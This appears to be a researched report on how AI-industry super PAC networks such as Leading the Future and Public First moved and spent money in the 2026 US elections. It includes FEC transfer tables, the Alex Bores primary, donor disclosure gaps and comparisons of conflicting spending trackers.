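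The two larger networks also took part in state politics. Leading the Future gave money to a PAC that supported Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. By August, super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate were spending on state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

### Following the money from donor to ad

Leading the Future is itself a super PAC, but most of the money it pays out goes to its affiliates, which then buy the ads. The Public First network has an extra layer, because Public First PAC also passes on most of its money. Koltai found these transfers in FEC filings:

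| From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | $20 million |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | $20 million |
| Public First Action | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.4 million |
| Public First Action | Defending Our Values PAC | $7.9 million |
| Public First Action | Public First PAC | $1 million |
| Public First PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $4 million |
| Public First PAC | Defending Our Values PAC | $300,000 |

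Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million, 77% of it to its two affiliates. A tracker that followed only Leading the Future would have found few of the network's ads. If it used only 24/48-hour reports, it would also have missed the transfers, because they aren't independent expenditures.

Following only Think Big wouldn't work much better, because its Schedule E entries list the ads about Democrats but not American Mission's ads about Republicans. Its periodic reports list Leading the Future as the main donor, so to connect an ad to the Brockmans, a reader has to go from Think Big's Schedule E entry to its periodic report, and then to Leading the Future's periodic report.

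A tracker that follows every committee in the network will count some money twice if it adds up all their disbursements, because these include transfers between the committees. If Think Big and American Mission had each spent the whole $20 million they received, the three committees would have reported $92 million in disbursements, although only $52 million had left the network. The tracker can avoid this by subtracting the transfers or by counting only independent expenditures.

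Donation totals have the same problem. The front page of White's *Tech Influence Watch* warns users not to add its three main figures together, because they measure the same money at different stages. Citation Needed's *Money flow*, part of the same site, shows the overlap using figures from earlier in the year for crypto and AI combined. Companies and individuals had given $387.1 million, and super PACs had taken in $311.9 million and spent $91.6 million on candidates. The first two figures both include the same $215.8 million.

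Grouping donors by exact name can also split one donor into two. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $12.75 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC from "Public First Action Inc" and another $2.65 million from "Public First Action". The two amounts add up to Koltai's figure of $15.4 million, so the names almost certainly refer to the same donor.

Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that Think Big received $24.5 million from Leading the Future through October 14, while Koltai reports $20 million. The difference may come from different cutoff dates, or Koltai may have left out transfers made in 2025, when Leading the Future disbursed about $11 million, according to its year-end report.

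#### Money that leaves the network

Some political networks also fund groups that outsiders may not associate with them. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, citing Punchbowl News, reports that Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that spent $621,000 against Saikat Chakrabarti in California's 11th district. A tracker limited to the three Public First super PACs would have missed that race.

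The companies that receive the money can be just as hard to trace. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed an FEC complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of unlawfully concealing who was really being paid. Every entry in a five-page report that Think Big filed on June 10 lists the same payee, Lantern Production Consultants in Sparks, Nevada, for television, digital ads, or direct mail. That is consistent with the complaint but doesn't prove a violation, since a committee may hire one firm to manage all its advertising. The FEC could not rule on the complaint because it lacked a quorum.

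### What the nonprofits conceal

Jobs and Democracy PAC has to name Public First Action as a donor, but Public First Action, a nonprofit, doesn't have to name its own donors. The public can therefore see that Public First Action gave $24.3 million to the three super PACs, but not who originally provided the money. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI. Citation Needed argues that passing money through these layers obscures its source.

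A 501(c)(4) can also hide spending. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that in May, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators and promoted them through "paid awareness campaigns" by Build American AI, without disclosing the amounts. Public First Action ran an ad telling voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him about AI safeguards. The ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, so it was presumably not an independent expenditure. Leading the Future had also announced its support for Gottheimer, a Democrat, so both networks were promoting him.

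#### Anthropic's condition

In February 2026, Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. Journalists widely assumed the gift would pay for election ads, until an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's article *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* notes that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the assumption before then. The ambiguity probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and donors may have thought it had more money for campaigns than it did.

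Anthropic disclosed the condition after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. The timing doesn't show that the law was the reason for the condition. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it announced that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state, or local candidate.

The condition raised the question of who was funding the super PACs. When Transformer published its article, they had reported $3.48 million in spending, but FEC records showed only one gift from Public First Action, for $50,000. The next periodic reports identified more of the funding. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, Jobs and Democracy PAC had received $3.4 million from Public First groups, and Defending Our Values PAC had received $2.15 million from Public First Action.

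Public First Action appears to have had enough money from donors other than Anthropic to pay for these transfers. By June 30, it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that. The remaining $60 million or more is over twice the $24.3 million that Koltai found going to the super PACs. The $80 million may include direct gifts to the PACs, but these seem to have been fairly small.

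A few of the direct donors are public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network's super PACs $1 million, and the company's condition wouldn't apply to that donation. Jan Leike, an Anthropic employee, gave Jobs and Democracy PAC $100,000. But about 94% of the $20.74 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by September 30 came from Public First Action and Public First PAC.

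Anthropic's gifts could still have helped the super PACs indirectly. If Anthropic paid for staff and public education, Public First Action could put more of its other donations into elections. The gifts could also have raised the amount the group could spend on elections under federal tax rules, which bar a 501(c)(4) from making campaign activity its primary activity. People usually take this to mean that campaign activity must be less than half of the group's spending. If Public First Action spent $40 million from Anthropic on education and $30 million from other donors on elections, elections would account for 43% of its spending. Without Anthropic's money, it would have needed more than $30 million in other nonpolitical spending to stay under half.

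None of this would violate the condition as Anthropic described it. Checking whether Public First Action followed it would require the group's internal accounts, which are not public.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The networks' biggest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblymember, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

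The figure for Public First is less certain than the one for Think Big. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis of FEC records, puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million. Subtracting Think Big's share leaves about $13.1 million for Public First. A tracker by an unidentified author put Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending at $10.8 million the day before the primary. Later filings would explain some of the difference, but it isn't clear why the totals still differed in the fall.

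#### Television, digital ads, and mail

The unidentified author broke down many of the filings by type of media. The table compares the site's early-June figures with reports the two super PACs filed on June 10. The June 10 amounts come from Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) and the Jobs and Democracy PAC report, except for the $36,000 in production costs, which comes from the tracker.

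| Type of spending | Think Big, early June | Jobs and Democracy, early June | Think Big, June 10 | Jobs and Democracy, June 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, cable, and streaming | About $2 million | $154,000 | $252,333.33 | $212,520.26 |
| Digital | $23,000 | $159,000 | $23,333.33 | $209,268.79 |
| Mail | $82,000 | $147,000 | None | None |
| Production | $20,000 | None listed | None | $36,000 |

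Think Big relied heavily on television in both periods. Jobs and Democracy PAC divided its money more evenly, and mail made up about a third of its early June spending. Its mix changed quickly, so a single filing is a poor guide to a whole campaign. A few days after the June 10 report, the tracker listed $949,000 in digital spending by Jobs and Democracy PAC and $349,000 in television spending.

The tracker lists Think Big's direct mail against Bores at about $82,000 in April, May, and June, which suggests fairly regular mailings to lists of about the same size. These figures are plausible, but the June 10 reports can't confirm them because neither includes mail about Bores.

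The June 10 reports allow a check on the tracker's accuracy. It correctly listed the Jobs and Democracy PAC report at $458,000, including production costs. For Think Big, it added $252,000, which matches the television, cable, and streaming entries but omits $23,333.33 for digital advertising. Its running total against Bores was also off, at $6.57 million compared with the $6,471,051.97 Think Big reported for the year to date.

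A larger discrepancy involves American Mission's support for Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana. In May, the tracker showed that support jumping from $590,000 to $877,000, but after the election Sataua still found only $590,428 in FEC data. The tracker may have counted some payments twice or assigned them to the wrong candidate. It is useful for finding filings, but anyone quoting an amount from it should check the original filing.

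#### What the result meant

Bores finished second in the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another assemblymember. Think Big had wanted Bores to lose, but Lasher had also co-sponsored the state AI law and campaigned on AI safety, so he may not vote very differently from Bores on AI.

White told NPR before the result that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI regulation and that the networks were mainly sending a message to other candidates. Those candidates might conclude that supporting regulation would bring millions of dollars in attack ads, or that it would bring even more money from the other side. The ads also seem to have made Bores better known in a crowded field, according to WYSU.

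### What the ads talked about

Voters would often have had trouble telling that the AI industry was paying for the networks' ads. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns in Google's archive of political ads and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future was the main funder of both ads.

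The Public First super PACs did the same. In Texas, Defending Our Values PAC supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, and Jobs and Democracy PAC supported the Democrat Colin Allred, with a different message about Trump for each audience. Both networks evidently chose whatever message they expected to work in the district. That makes sense if the goal is to elect a friendly lawmaker, but it makes it hard to tell from the ads why the donors paid for them.

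Koltai's study covered only video on Google's services, so it can't show whether the networks' mail or television ads were more open about AI. The number of campaigns also doesn't show how much was spent on each, because a campaign with a tiny budget counts the same as one that reached a whole state.

*I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post introducing the site AI Vote Guide, similarly reports that most of the ads were about healthcare, the cost of living, and corruption. But the post doesn't explain how its creator classified them, so it adds little to Koltai's evidence.

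### How much the AI groups spent

By Election Day, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). America PAC alone had disclosed more than $171 million, over twice as much.

The other published totals use different dates and definitions. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (Tech Oversight Project, 2026) covers 17 PACs. *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) covers only the two main networks and gives a total of $59.2 million, with $50.7 million for the primaries and $8.5 million for the general election so far. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) includes only groups that want lighter regulation.

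| Source | Date | Total spent | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project | June 12 | More than $54 million | 17 PACs |
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | June 22 | $47.1 million | The two main networks and Meta's groups |
| The Intercept | October 30 | $59.2 million | The two main networks |
| Rouhandeh | October 30 | More than $29 million | Pro-industry groups only |
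| White | November 3 | $79 million | AI super PACs in House and Senate races |

White's total is higher than The Intercept's partly because it includes smaller groups. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million to help Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race and $810,000 to help Susan Collins in Maine. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million to support Bores.

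Rouhandeh's total seems to leave out attack ads. Its $11 million for Democrats is close to the $10.6 million that Think Big spent supporting candidates, and adding the $8.16 million spent against Bores would have made it much higher. Rouhandeh's article names Ritchie Torres as the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from pro-AI groups, but Transformer lists four: Torres, McAdams, Jesse Jackson Jr., and Melissa Bean.

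White reports that $50.2 million of the AI money benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. The Democratic figure probably includes Think Big's attacks on Bores, since attacking one Democrat in a primary helps the others. The larger Democratic total therefore doesn't show that the industry preferred Democrats in November.

Even totals from the same agency can differ. Sataua found that Think Big had spent $259,574 to support Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat. Transformer's figure is $50,000 higher, at $309,574. Sataua's article links to an FEC search that excludes 24/48-hour reports, so its total probably omits a payment made after the last periodic report before the election.

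#### Money raised

Donation totals are much higher than spending totals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives, and investors to super PACs and nonprofits by late September. Tech Oversight Project's count was higher, at more than $237 million raised by June, possibly because it included Meta's groups.

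Much of that money didn't go to ads about federal candidates. Anthropic had barred its $40 million from being used for elections, Meta had set aside $65 million in its two dormant committees, and Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the vote. The rest of the gap could include spending on state races, overhead, and issue ads. White's site can't show how much went to each because it doesn't cover state campaign finance or spending that groups don't disclose to the FEC, according to Citation Needed.

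### From primaries to the general election

The networks spent most heavily in the primaries, where The Intercept counted $50.7 million, 42% of it in Bores's race. Using FEC records and independent race ratings, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. That is about $3 million if the 5% is a share of the $59.2 million.

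The Intercept's estimate of $3 million for all contested races combined depends on which races and groups are counted. American Mission and another super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Both figures could be right, because some of the $4.8 million went toward Graham's primary runoff, and The Intercept may not have counted Building the Future as part of the network.

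Transformer counts Building the Future as part of Leading the Future's network and lists $2.51 million in spending on Graham, about half of the total. Building the Future had reported no receipts through September 30, and a tracker covering only Leading the Future's two main affiliates would have omitted it.

Leading the Future held back in the general election even though it had money to spend. As of October 26, it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and its network still had $34 million in cash. It eventually spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Campaign finance experts told The Intercept that the industry had recognized how unpopular AI and data centers had become. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the nickname "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not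 working.

But spending in safe seats can also be a deliberate strategy. Sledge suggested the goal may be to buy a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation. A small donation to a candidate who is certain to win could do that without risking a public defeat. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, a crypto network that has long given to likely winners.

This strategy makes win rates misleading. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined Fairshake's claim to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races and found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI groups' win rates can mislead in the same way. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reported a "clean sweep" for AI-backed candidates in the May 19 primaries, but one of the five winners was an incumbent who got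 78% of the vote.

Most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest general-election races. In Montana, American Mission's candidate, Flint, conceded. In Florida, Public First's Defending Our Values PAC spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, who lost to Moskowitz, the candidate supported by Leading the Future's Think Big. In Colorado, Evans lost, as Public First had wanted.
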